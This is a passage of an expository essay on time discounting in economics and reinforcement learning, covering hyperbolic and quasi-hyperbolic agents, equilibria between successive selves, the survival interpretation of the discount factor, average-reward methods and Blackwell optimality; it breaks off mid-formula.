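Laibson applied quasi-hyperbolic discounting to individual saving in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). Suppose a woman has 120 to spend over three years, at no interest, and her satisfaction each year is the logarithm of what she spends. With β = 0.5 and γ = 1, every later year counts half as much as the current one. In year 1 her ideal plan is to spend 60, 30 and 30. In year 2, that year counts twice as much as year 3, so she spends 40 of the remaining 60 and leaves 20 for year 3.

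Foreseeing this doesn't change what she spends in year 1, because naive and sophisticated savers spend the same amounts when satisfaction is logarithmic. But it does give her a reason to lock money away. Laibson's saver can hold an asset that pays out one period after she orders its sale. If our saver puts 30 into it in year 1 and can't borrow against it, she has only 30 to spend in year 2. If she orders the sale in year 2, the money arrives in year 3, so she spends 60, 30 and 30 as she originally planned.

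By her year-2 weights this is worse than 40 and 20, so the asset holds her to her year-1 preferences, as the gym contract did. Laibson concluded that financial innovation could make such people worse off, because easy credit lets them spend wealth that was locked up. He suggested that this might help explain the fall in American saving rates.

### Several equilibria

A game with a last step, like the one in the gym example, can be solved by working backwards. This method can't be applied directly to a game that never ends, but Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a game still has at least one equilibrium if the sets of actions and observations are finite and the value still to come shrinks to zero in the distant future. They cut the game off after some number of steps, find an equilibrium by working backwards, and repeat this with later and later cut-offs. A subsequence of the resulting policies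 converges to a limit, which is an equilibrium of the endless game.

There can be more than one equilibrium. The waiting game, with rewards of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, has exactly two for the agent that looks only two steps ahead. If the agent will stop at the next step, it prefers to wait now, since the next reward is larger. If it will not stop at the next step, waiting brings no reward within its horizon, so it stops now. Stopping and waiting must therefore alternate. In one equilibrium the agent stops at the first step for 1/2, and in the other it stops at the second step for 2/3.

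Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first player can select the better equilibrium because it moves first. But the second player could reason the same way. At the second step, stopping yields 2/3, while switching to the other equilibrium yields 3/4 one step later. If every player may reselect, the agent again waits forever. So sophistication requires a way to hold later players to one equilibrium, which is itself a small commitment. Lattimore and Hutter find the selection problem surprisingly understudied and count it as another reason to prefer time-consistent weights.

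Even short games can have several equilibria if a later player is indifferent. Suppose an agent with d(t) = 1/(1+t) can take a reward of 0.6 now or wait. If it waits, it chooses at the next step between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 one step later. The later player values both at 1. The first player values them at 0.5 and about 0.67, so it should take the 0.6 if the later player will choose the 1, and wait if the later player will choose the 2. Both policies are equilibria, but the first player does better under the second.

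Tossing a fair coin between the two policies at each step does not give an equilibrium, because waiting would then be worth 0.58 on average and the first player should take the certain 0.6 instead. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a mixture of two sophisticated policies need not be sophisticated. To single out one standard policy, they assume that an indifferent player chooses among its best actions with equal probability. They show that exactly one sophisticated policy meets this condition in tasks of bounded length.

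Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which no single weighting of rewards would lead a maximising agent to behave as a sophisticated agent does. A modeller therefore cannot always treat a sophisticated agent as an ordinary one with different weights.

### Equilibria that need chance

Lattimore and Hutter let each action depend on everything that has happened so far. Many economists look for simpler equilibria in which each action depends only on the present state, and these may require the agent to randomise.

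For example, suppose filing a tax return has a payoff of −1 that day and 4 the next day, when the refund arrives. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, filing today is worth −1 + 0.45 × 4 = 0.8, and filing tomorrow is worth 0.45 × (−1) + 0.405 × 4 = 1.17. "Always file" can't be an equilibrium, because today's player would rather wait for tomorrow's player to file. "Never file" can't be one either, because filing today is better than never filing. But filing with a probability of about 18% each day is an equilibrium, because waiting is then also worth 0.8 and no player has a reason to depart from the rule.

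If the rule may also depend on the date, filing only on every fifth day is an equilibrium without any randomness. On a filing day, waiting for the next one is worth 0.77, less than the 0.8 from filing immediately. On every other day, waiting is better than filing. The cycle can start on any of five days, so there are five such equilibria, worth between 0.8 and 1.17 to today's player.

In *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, Cao and Wang (2026) prove that randomised equilibria exist in a much larger class of problems, with infinitely many states and unbounded rewards. They add a small bonus for unpredictability, measured by entropy and weighted by λ, to every player's objective. Each player then has exactly one best response, which is to choose actions with probability proportional to e^(value/λ). This response varies smoothly with what later players do, so a fixed-point theorem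 guarantees an equilibrium. They then let λ shrink to zero and show that some sequence of these equilibria approaches an equilibrium of the original problem.

They also study how to compute an equilibrium using policy iteration, which starts with a guess about future values, finds the best response, works out the values that this response produces, and repeats. If discounting is strong enough, this method converges quickly to the only equilibrium of the problem with the bonus.

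It can fail under weak discounting, as Cao and Wang show with a two-state example. In the bad state, the agent loses 2 per step. It can leave for a state where it loses nothing, but leaving with certainty adds a loss of 4. The discount function is ½ × 0.99ᵗ + ½ × 0.01ᵗ, which is close to quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.5, and λ is 0.01.

If later players nearly always stay, the future is worth about −50, so the best response is to leave immediately. If later players leave immediately, the future is worth only about −3, so it is better to stay and let the next player leave instead. Policy iteration alternates between these two answers forever, even though the problem that includes the bonus has an equilibrium. In an ordinary MDP with a constant γ, each round of policy iteration produces a policy at least as good as the previous one. Here an improvement for one player changes what the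 others want to do.

### Where the Bellman equation breaks down

The ordinary Bellman equation relies on the present and later players agreeing about the later part of the plan, and in the gym example they disagree. At the gym, exercising and enjoying the benefits are together worth −1. At the start, the same two steps add −8 + 10 = 2 to the value of the plan, and no positive discount factor can turn −1 into 2.

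For a resolute agent, a different recursion works. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, give each state a separate value at each elapsed time t, and use the one-step factor d(t+1)/d(t) in place of γ:

Q_t(s,a) = R(s,a) + [d(t+1)/d(t)] × max Q_{t+1}(s′,a′).

Here Q is the value of taking action a in state s, and the maximum is over the next action a′. With random transitions, the last term is an average over next states. At the gym, t is 1 and the factor is 2/3, so exercising is worth −16 + 2/3 × 30 = 4. At the start, the factor is 1/2, so buying is worth −1 + 1/2 × 4 = 1, as it should be.

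Treating changing preferences as real makes the problem larger, since the agent needs a value for every state at every time. Hyperbolic one-step factors also approach 1, so errors in the recursion no longer shrink at the steady rate that a fixed γ below 1 guarantees. A reward of 1 per step forever has infinite value under 1/(1+kt), which is why Skalse and Abate mostly restrict themselves to tasks that end. Moghimi and colleagues either assume a known last step or cap the one-step factor below 1.

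A sophisticated agent has a different difficulty. It must predict its later actions using its later weights, but evaluate them using its present weights. It therefore can't simply reuse the value that its later self assigns to the future.

### Learning with many discount factors

Fedus and colleagues found a way to discount hyperbolically with standard learning methods. They use the fact that a hyperbolic discount function is an average of exponential ones:

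1/(1+kt) = ∫₀¹ γᵏᵗ dγ.

With k = 1, for example, the average of γ between 0 and 1 is 1/2, the average of γ² is 1/3 and the average of γ³ is 1/4. So for any fixed policy, the hyperbolic value of an action is the average of its exponential values. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, can learn each exponential value separately.

In practice, a single neural network learns values for a limited number of discount factors. The factors share most of the network, but each has its own output. The agent computes a weighted sum of these outputs for each action and takes the action with the highest sum.

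Fedus and colleagues added the method to Rainbow, a strong learning program, and tested it on 19 Atari games. The hyperbolic version beat plain Rainbow in 14. They then trained a control version that learned all the horizons but chose its actions with a single exponential factor, and it did almost as well. The improvement apparently came from learning to predict over several horizons, which helps the network represent the game, and not from acting hyperbolically.

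Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* that an agent of this kind has one fixed policy, whereas the best policy under hyperbolic discounting depends on how much time has passed. In the gym example, the agent is naive in that it takes a new average at each step, as if the episode had just begun. It buys the membership, then calculates that exercising has an average value of −16 + 15 = −1 and goes home.

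Moghimi and colleagues repair the method by changing the weights during the episode. After t steps, they multiply the weight on each factor γ by γᵗ and rescale the weights to add up to 1. Small factors soon have almost no weight, so the agent becomes more patient. In the gym example, this agent would keep to its plan and exercise.

Moghimi and colleagues call their agent time-consistent, which is correct but easy to misread. The agent is resolute, meaning it follows the preferences it had at the start. Its discount weights are attached to dates, like those of the factory owner whose lease ends on a known day, so it is time-consistent but not time-invariant. It may refuse to wait a day for a larger reward early in an episode and agree to wait a day for the same reward later. Moghimi and colleagues describe this as capturing preference reversals, but the agent hasn't changed its mind, because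 it planned both choices at the start.

One of their experiments also needs caution, because steeper discounting alone could explain the difference in behaviour. An investor can buy an early goal worth 1,000 halfway through the problem, or try to afford one worth 2,000 at the end. Over 30 periods, a hyperbolic agent with k = 0.05 bought the early goal in 44% of simulated runs, compared with 28% for an exponential agent with γ = 0.99. But rewards come on only two dates, and the hyperbolic agent gives the later one 0.7 times the weight of the earlier one. An exponential agent with γ ≈ 0.976 would do the same. Matching the hyperbolic agent in a ten-period version would take γ ≈ 0.964, so both versions are needed to rule out a single constant factor.

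### The 2026 Atari comparison

Moghimi and colleagues also trained their agent on 50 Atari games, using ten discount factors and k = 0.05. Each agent played for 10 million steps, or 40 million frames, which is a fifth of the usual amount. They ran every game three times and compared the average scores with those of four other agents:

| Comparison agent | Receives elapsed time? | Games in which the resolute agent scored higher | Its median improvement |
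|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hyperbolic weights | No | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| Fixed hyperbolic weights | Yes | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Ten factors, acting on the largest | No | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| One factor, γ = 0.99 | No | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

The second row is the fairest test of changing the weights, because both agents receive the same information. The median gain there is less than half that in the first row, which suggests that knowing the time accounts for much of the difference. The large gain in the last row combines the effects of changing weights, several horizons and elapsed time. Moghimi and colleagues left out five especially hard games, and with three runs per game, the results for individual games are rough.

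Greater patience late in an episode might also explain some of the gain, since the score counts late points as much as early ones. The third row is evidence that this is not the whole explanation, because an agent that always acted on its most patient factor still did worse in 36 games. However, that agent did not know the time.

The experiment supports the practical conclusion that a program with a hyperbolic objective should usually stick to the plan that was best at the start. It can't show whether later preferences deserve to be overruled, because the game score doesn't reflect them. None of the agents played the game between successive selves, either. Cao and Wang note that learning algorithms for hyperbolic discounting have mostly been designed to find plans fixed in advance, while their own method is designed to find equilibria. The numerical example in which it converges has six states.

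## The case for reading the discount factor as a chance of survival

Discounting could be part of what an agent expects. A reward due in ten days may never arrive, because the payer goes bankrupt, the game ends or the agent dies, so even an agent that cares equally about every day should give it less weight. Defenders of a constant γ and defenders of changing preferences both treat discounting as part of what the agent wants.

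### Discounting without a discount factor

For any MDP with a discount factor γ, we can build a second MDP that has no discounting but can end. After each step, the second MDP ends with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does, and gives no reward after that. Otherwise it continues as the first one would.

The reward at step t arrives only if the second process has got through t chances to stop, which happens with probability γᵗ. Stopping doesn't depend on the state or the action, so the expected reward at step t is γᵗ times what it is in the first process. The expected total, with no discounting, is therefore

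E[R₀] + γE[R₁] + γ²E[R₂] + …

This is the expected discounted sum in the first process. The two are equal for every policy, so the same policies are best in both. The Bellman equation also shows this, because the term γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′) has the same value whether γ multiplies the future values or the transition probabilities. In the second case, the probabilities add up to γ, and the remaining 1 − γ is the chance of moving to an end state worth 0.

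Suppose the factory with the worn machine has a one-in-ten chance of closing each night. Then 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 is the chance that the factory is still open when the machine returns from the workshop, and 20 is the refitted machine's expected earnings from then on. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the expected number of working days, 10 including today. Lattimore and Hutter offer this reading as a philosophical justification for exponential discounting. In their version, the agent dies with probability 1 − γ at each step and doesn't care what happens afterwards.

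The equivalence holds only for averages. The worn machine is worth exactly 10 with a discount factor, but with a risk of closure, 10 is the mean of its possible earnings, which would be 1 if the factory closes tonight and 40 if the factory lasts 40 days. An owner who dislikes risk would treat the two cases differently.

### An unknown risk

In continuous time, the hazard rate λ is the risk per unit of time. If it is constant, the chance of surviving until time t is e^(−λt), so γ = e^(−λ). Fedus and colleagues point out that an agent with one fixed γ therefore acts as if it knew the hazard rate exactly.

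In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou asked what happens if the hazard is constant but unknown. Suppose the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which has density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Its expected chance of survival is the average of e^(−λt) over these beliefs:

S(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ÷ (1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt).

This is exactly the hyperbolic discount function. It falls slowly at long delays because nearly all the chance of surviving that long comes from the possibility that the hazard is low. With k = 0.2 per day, the chance of lasting 30 days is 1/7, or about 14%. If the agent knew the hazard was 0.2, the chance would be only 0.25%.

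Fedus and colleagues used the same kind of average to train their hyperbolic agent from many exponential ones. It also appears when members of a group discount at different rates. In the survival reading, the weights in the average are beliefs.

Schultheis and colleagues use a wider family of beliefs, the gamma distributions, which give S(t) = 1/(1+t/β₀)^α₀. Sozou's case is α₀ = 1 and β₀ = 1/k. Schultheis and colleagues prove that the value of a steady positive reward is infinite if α₀ is 1 or less. An agent with Sozou's beliefs is sure to die eventually, yet its expected lifetime is infinite, because it can't rule out hazards very close to zero. With α₀ = 2 and β₀ = 5 days, the expected lifetime is 5 days.

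### Thirty days later

The $100 and $110 example shows how this affects time consistency. Suppose k = 0.2 per day and the same unknown hazard threatens both payments. On day 0, the agent prefers $100 immediately to $110 the next day, but also prefers $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30. Suppose thirty days then pass and both payments are still on offer.

An agent that learns from this multiplies its original beliefs, proportional to e^(−5λ), by e^(−30λ), the chance of surviving 30 days at hazard λ. The result is proportional to e^(−35λ), an exponential distribution with mean 1/35, so its k falls from 0.2 to about 0.029.

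| Day of choice | Payments | k | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Days 0 and 1 | 0.2 | $100 | $91.67 |
| 0 | Days 30 and 31 | 0.2 | $14.29 | $15.28 |
| 30, after updating | Days 30 and 31 | 0.029 | $100 | $106.94 |
| 30, without updating | Days 30 and 31 | 0.2 | $100 | $91.67 |

The agent that updates still waits for the $110. It is time-consistent, but it violates stationarity because its two choices on day 0 differ. It also violates time invariance, because it refuses to wait a day on day 0 but agrees to on day 30. The agent that applies k = 0.2 afresh takes the $100 and abandons its plan.

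Updating multiplies both of the day-0 values, $14.29 and $15.28, by 7, which can't change their order. In general, an agent that has survived until time t divides all its later weights by S(t). Lattimore and Hutter proved that this rescaling is necessary and sufficient for time consistency, so the result holds for every pattern of risk, not just Sozou's. Resolute agents need a reason to let their first preferences overrule their later ones, but this agent doesn't, because it wants the same thing throughout and has only learned more about its chances.

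However, applying k = 0.2 afresh is sometimes correct. If a different person offers the choice on day 30, the first payer's reliability is little evidence about the second's, so it is sensible to treat the choice as new and take the $100.

### Changes of mind

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, object that Sozou's model doesn't explain the more interesting kind of reversal. In February, most people would rather do seven hours of tax work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but as 1 April approaches, they want to postpone it. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that the model implies the opposite, because someone whose task still remains should now think the hazard is lower and be more determined not to delay. This slightly overstates the point, since updating rescales the weights on both dates equally and leaves their ratio unchanged, but the model still gives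 her no reason to postpone.

Dasgupta and Maskin instead assume uncertainty about when a reward will come, as well as whether it will. Imagine a blackbird that can watch only one of two bushes. The raspberries are worth 100 and are due to ripen on day 5, and the blackberries are worth 120 and are due on day 10. Either may ripen early, with a chance of 8% for each day before the due date, and crows may eat the fruit first, at a hazard of 0.1 per day. By their formula, the blackberries are worth 69.5 at the start and the raspberries 67.9. If nothing has ripened by day 4, the bird should switch to the raspberries, which are then worth 91.0. The blackberries are then worth only 83.1, because much of their initial value came from the chance that they would ripen early.

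The bird's change of mind is time-consistent because the bird has learned that the fruit was not early. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution turned such calculations into urges, which mislead animals and people when the timing is unusual. When the dates are certain, an urge to switch is no longer an accurate forecast, so the survival reading can explain where the urge came from but can't justify acting on it.

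### Rising and falling hazards

A discount factor can also combine risk with preference. In *Diminishing Impatience*, Halevy (2005) multiplies a pure time preference by a chance of survival. Halevy proves that, whatever pattern the hazard follows, an agent that updates its beliefs correctly is time-consistent exactly when its pure time preference is exponential. If the hazard falls with time, the agent looks less impatient about delays further in the future.

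In Halevy's simplest example, one promise in ten is worthless and the rest are good. An agent with no pure time preference values $110 tomorrow at $99, so it takes $100 now. If the choice is instead between $100 on day 30 and $110 a day later, both payments carry the same risk, so the agent prefers the $110. The resulting weights are quasi-hyperbolic, with β = 0.9 and γ = 1. If the $100 arrives on day 30, the agent concludes that the promise was good, no longer applies β, and waits for the $110 as planned.

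Death fits this explanation badly, because the human hazard rises with age after childhood. Halevy answers that people don't know how frail they are, and that each year they survive is evidence that they are robust. This learning has to lower the expected hazard faster than ageing raises it. If beliefs about frailty are exponential, that requires the initial expected yearly hazard to exceed the proportional rate at which the hazard grows with age. Adult death rates double about every eight years, or grow by roughly 9% a year, so a young adult would have to expect about a 9% chance of dying in the first year. Doubt about whether promises will be kept is a far more plausible source of falling hazards, and Halevy intends "uncertain lifetime" to include it.

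Schultheis and colleagues allow any distribution of end times. They read a discount function that starts at 1 and falls to 0 as a survival function S(t), whose hazard at time t is −S′(t)/S(t). Suppose an office will close for good on one of the next ten days, each equally likely, so that S(t) = 1 − t/10. Someone due a payment there would wait a day to get $115 instead of $100, since 0.9 × 115 = 103.5. But she would rather have $100 on day 5 than $115 on day 6, because those are worth $50 and $46 to her now, and this switch from patience to impatience is the reverse of the hyperbolic pattern.

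Unless the hazard is constant, the agent's values depend on elapsed time, as a resolute agent's do. Schultheis and colleagues train a neural network to output these values, using a continuous-time version of the Bellman equation in which the current hazard replaces the fixed discount rate.

### Risks the agent can change

Risks usually depend on where the agent is and what it does. The survival reading easily accounts for this by multiplying each transition probability by the chance of surviving that step, an idea close to Martha White's transition-based discounting.

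The survival reading also implies that an agent should try to reduce the risk. Suppose safety work would cut the factory's daily chance of closing from 10% to 5%. Sending the machine to be refitted would then be worth 0.95⁵ × 40 ≈ 30.95 instead of 11.81, so the owner should pay up to about 19 for the work. If her discount factor of 0.9 reflects only impatience, the work is worth nothing to her. Two owners who run the machine identically can therefore disagree about whether to pay for the safety work.

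When actions affect survival, the zero point of the reward scale also matters. With a fixed γ, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to the value of every policy in an endless task, so the best policy stays the same. If some policies keep the agent alive longer, the agent receives the constant more often under those policies, so adding it can change which policy is best.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which a safe action has a reward of 1 and a dangerous one has a reward of 2 but an even chance of killing the agent before it receives the reward. If successive rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the dangerous one is worth 2/3. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes the rewards to −2 and −1. Always choosing the safe action is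 then worth −2 and always choosing the dangerous one is worth −1/3, so the agent should choose the action that risks death.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove more generally that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are always negative. They also study AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns from experience. AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1, and they read the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying. As AIXI survives, this estimate shrinks towards zero on the path it actually follows, even if the true risk stays the same. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. It may only reflect hypotheses that no longer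 yield predictions.

### Letting the environment do the discounting

If γ represents only risk, it belongs in the transition probabilities, and the agent should add up its rewards without discounting them. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), Legg and Hutter proposed removing the discount factor for a related reason. They wanted to score an agent by its performance across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones, but any fixed γ would build a time-scale into the score. Their longer *Universal Intelligence* (2007) explains that a horizon of five steps is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and that for every horizon some task needs a longer one.

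They therefore dropped γ and required that the total reward from an environment never exceed 1. The sum is then finite, and any preference for earlier rewards is already built into their sizes. For instance, the worn machine could give a reward of 0.05 × 0.9ᵗ on day t and the refitted machine twice that. The undiscounted totals are 0.5 for running the worn machine and about 0.59 for the refit, the same ratio as 10 to 11.81.

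The proposal, however, puts time preference into the rewards rather than the chance of survival. Legg and Hutter concede that a universe has no notion of reward. They say that, strictly, a separate goal system should interpret the state of the world and assign rewards, and the limit on the total would belong to that system. So someone still has to decide that the fiftieth day's output earns less reward than the first's, and this remains a choice rather than a fact about the world even when it is built into the environment.

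Later researchers disagree about the proposal. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) adopts it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) objects that nobody can tell in practice whether a given program will stay within the limit, and uses trials of fixed length instead. Lattimore and Hutter find the idea elegant because environments can express far more complex preferences than a discount function can, but they note that an explicit discount lets whoever controls the agent directly adjust how short-sighted it is.

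Sozou assumed that a delayed reward is worth its size multiplied by the chance of getting it. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* notes that this assumption excludes any dislike of the wait itself. It implies that someone who was certain to receive a payment, and to be alive to enjoy it, would not discount it at all. If she would still want it sooner, part of her discounting is preference. Her choices between dated payments can't show how large that part is, because a discount factor of 0.9 could be all risk, all impatience or a product of the two. To separate them, an observer would have to change the risk or find out what she believes about it.

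### Are the risks believable?

The survival reading is realistic for a lender. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* points out that a creditor should charge interest in line with the risk of default. If there is a 10% chance each year of losing the whole loan, a risk-neutral lender breaks even at an interest rate of about 11%, and can check the 10% estimate against default records.

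This reading is less plausible for the hyperbolic agent in the $100 and $110 example. With k = 0.2 per day, the agent would have to believe that a payment due in 30 days has an 86% chance of never arriving. Even the lower k = 1/9 implies a 77% chance. Few people hold such beliefs about an employer or a university laboratory, so most of the discounting in these examples would need another explanation.

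Typical discount factors in reinforcement learning are also hard to interpret as risks. An Atari agent usually makes about 15 decisions per second. If γ were the chance of surviving each decision, γ = 0.99 would mean that games lasted less than seven seconds on average, and γ = 0.999 would mean just over a minute. Many games last much longer. The transition probabilities also already include the chance of losing the game, so a γ that represented the same risk would count it twice.

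Fedus and colleagues suggest that discounting can prepare an agent for dangers it did not meet in training. That would justify setting γ below 1, but the value of γ should then come from an estimate of those dangers rather than from tuning.

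## The case for treating the discount factor as a convenience

An engineer who lowers γ to stabilize training usually still cares about the future as much as before. But anyone who treats γ as part of the method and long-run reward as the real aim must explain how to measure that reward without discounting, since undiscounted sums can be infinite, and why pursuing it with a γ below 1 does little harm.

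### Ramsey's undiscounted sum

One reason to want an undiscounted objective comes from moral philosophy. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed that the nation does not discount later enjoyments. He thought that discounting them was "ethically indefensible" and came from weakness of imagination.

If the nation lasts for ever, its total enjoyment can be infinite under many plans. Ramsey therefore supposed that there is a highest obtainable rate of enjoyment, B, which he called Bliss. He minimised the total shortfall of enjoyment below B, because this total can be finite even when total enjoyment is infinite.

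John Maynard Keynes gave him a short derivation of the resulting rule. Suppose the nation saves z a year and enjoys itself at rate U. Spending £1 more this year brings extra enjoyment u, the marginal utility of money. But the nation then needs an extra 1/z of a year to accumulate the same capital, so its whole approach to Bliss comes 1/z of a year later, at a cost of (B − U)/z. At the best rate of saving the gain equals the cost:

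z × u = B − U.

In Ramsey's illustration, a family gets utility 3 from spending £200 a year, Bliss is 8, and spending an extra pound at that level adds about 1/60 to utility. A family with an income of £500 should then save £300 of it, because 300/60 = 5 = 8 − 3. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

He objected to discounting welfare merely because it comes later, which leaves room for discounting for risk. He thought the most serious factor he had neglected was the chance that wars or earthquakes would destroy the savings. He also worked out a version with a discount rate and remarked, much as Strotz would 27 years later, that the rate had to be constant if successive generations were to share the same preferences.

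### Ranking policies by where they lead

In reinforcement learning, the case against γ is strongest for continuing tasks, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre, where the agent's experience does not divide naturally into episodes. Naik, Shariff and colleagues, including Richard Sutton, argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) that discounting does not give such tasks a well-defined goal.

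Their argument starts from the usual definition of an optimal policy as one that does at least as well as every other policy from every state. Such a policy always exists if the agent can store a separate action for each state. Large problems have too many states for that, so the agent uses a neural network or some other approximation that can represent only some policies. Suppose the network can't distinguish state A from state B and has to choose the same action in both. If going left is better from A and going right is better from B, neither always going left nor always going right is best from every state, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

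A single score for each policy would let us rank them. One candidate is a weighted average of the policy's discounted value over states, J = Σ d(s)V(s), where V(s) is the discounted value in state s and d(s) is the fraction of time the policy spends there in the long run. We write r̄ for the policy's average reward per step.

1. By the Bellman equation, V(s) is the reward in s plus γ times the expected value of the next state.
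2. Average both sides over states, using the weights d(s). The rewards average to r̄.
3. If the present state is distributed according to d, so is the next one, because d describes the long run. The next state's value therefore also averages to J.
4. So J = r̄ + γJ, which gives

J = r̄/(1−γ).

The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so ranking policies by J is the same as ranking them by average reward, whatever γ is. Over a long life, each reward is counted once at full weight, once at γ, once at γ² and so on, and these weights add up to 1/(1−γ). Naik and colleagues point out that the same argument holds for any discount function that depends only on delay and has a finite sum. It doesn't cover hyperbolic weights, because their sum is infinite.

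Whether an agent ends up maximising average reward depends on its γ. Naik and colleagues show this with an agent that repeatedly chooses between going left for an immediate reward of 1 and going right for a reward of 2 on the fifth step. Suppose both routes take five steps and lead back to the choice.

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per step | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Discounted value at the choice, γ = 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.13 |
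| Discounted value averaged over states visited, γ = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Discounted value at the choice, γ = 0.9 | 2.44 | 3.20 |
| Discounted value averaged over states visited, γ = 0.9 | 2 | 4 |

With γ = 0.5, an ordinary discounting agent always goes left and earns half as much as it could. Going left gives a higher discounted return from every state, including those on the right-hand route. An agent about to collect the reward of 2 can expect a discounted return of 2.52 if it goes left from then on and 2.06 if it keeps going right. "Always right" has the higher average only because it spends its time in states that lead to a reward of 2, which "always left" never visits.

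The identity shows that γ makes no difference if we judge policies by the states they visit over an endless life. But someone who really does care half as much about each further step has no reason to judge them that way. She prefers going left wherever she is, and the identity doesn't show that she is wrong to.

### A fixed starting distribution

A simple way to give discounting a well-defined objective is to choose a distribution μ over starting states and score each policy by Σ μ(s)V(s). Any two policies can then be compared, whether or not they are representable, and γ affects the ranking.

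Naik and colleagues reject this objective for continuing tasks because they think it gives too much weight to the early part of the agent's life and to starting states that the agent may never see again. They accept that other fixed weightings could be useful in some applications, but regard them as an extension of the usual framework.

That makes the title of their paper too strong. With a fixed start, discounted reinforcement learning is an optimisation problem, and the only dispute left is whether the start deserves special weight. It does if γ expresses a preference for early rewards, but they assume the agent has no such preference.

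The discounted objective also ranks policies the same way as average reward if γ is the chance of surviving each step and a new agent starts from μ whenever the old one dies. On average, each agent collects a total reward of Σ μ(s)V(s) and lives for 1/(1−γ) steps. The average reward per step over many lives is therefore (1−γ)Σ μ(s)V(s), which is the discounted objective multiplied by a constant.

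### Maximising average reward directly

The average reward of a policy is its expected total over T steps, divided by T, as T grows without limit. It has its own version of the Bellman equation, in which r̄ is now the best average reward the agent can achieve:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) − r̄ + Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ].

Subtracting r̄ serves the same purpose as Ramsey's Bliss. The agent adds up how far each reward falls short of a benchmark, and V(s) measures how good state s is compared with other states.

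For the worn machine, the best average reward is 2 a day. If the refitted machine has value 0, the worn machine has value −10, because each of the five days in the workshop earns 2 less than that average. Running the worn machine for one more day before refitting it gives 1 − 2 − 10 = −11, which is worse than −10, so the owner can conclude without choosing a γ that she should send it to the workshop immediately.

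*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) explains why discounting is still easier to work with. If an algorithm starts with wrong values and applies the discounted Bellman equation repeatedly, each application multiplies its largest error by at most γ. Without γ this guarantee disappears, and the basic method may not converge. Using an average-reward method also requires knowing or assuming whether the environment can trap the agent in separate regions with different average rewards.

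Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, add that some of these assumptions are computationally hard to check even when the whole MDP is known. A tiny change in the policy can also make the average reward jump, so the average reward is hard to improve in small steps. But Naik and colleagues say that workable algorithms exist, including a version of Q-learning that is proven to converge.

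### Blackwell optimality

If a γ close to 1 led to the same policies as no discounting, we could keep the easy algorithms and still pursue the undiscounted objective. David Blackwell made this idea precise in 1962. A Blackwell optimal policy is optimal for every fixed discount factor close enough to 1, and any such policy also maximises average reward.

Blackwell proved that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has at least one. The proof goes as follows:

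1. Fix a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Its discounted values solve a set of linear equations, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ.
2. The difference between two such policies' values in a given state is also a ratio of polynomials. It is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many values of γ.
3. There are finitely many pairs of policies and finitely many states, so there is a largest γ below 1 at which any two values cross.
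4. Above that point no two policies change places. A policy that is optimal at one γ in this range is therefore optimal at all of them.

Grand-Clément and Petrik use the same argument to prove that every finite MDP has a Blackwell discount factor. This factor is the smallest number below 1 such that, for any γ above it, every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. For the worn machine it is about 0.87, where running and refitting are worth the same. If the workshop needed 1,000 days instead of five, the factor would be about 0.9993.

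Finding the discount factor from which a Blackwell optimal policy stays optimal is not enough, because another policy may tie with it at a higher one. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, an agent chooses between three actions worth 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first action is Blackwell optimal, and no other action beats it once γ reaches 1/2. But at γ = 3/4 the third action is also worth 1, so an agent using this γ might choose it, although it is worse at every other γ in that range. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4 rather than 1/2.

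### How close to 1?

Grand-Clément and Petrik also give a formula for a γ that is certain to be high enough, based on the number of states and the sizes of the rewards and probabilities. The formula is extremely conservative. When the worn machine is written as an MDP with six states, the formula guarantees only that the Blackwell discount factor is below about 1 − 10⁻⁶³.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, obtain a much better guarantee by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. Suppose there are n states, all rewards are whole numbers between −W and W, and all transition probabilities are fractions with denominator M. Then γ is high enough if

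1/γ − 1 < 1/(4WMⁿ⁻¹C),

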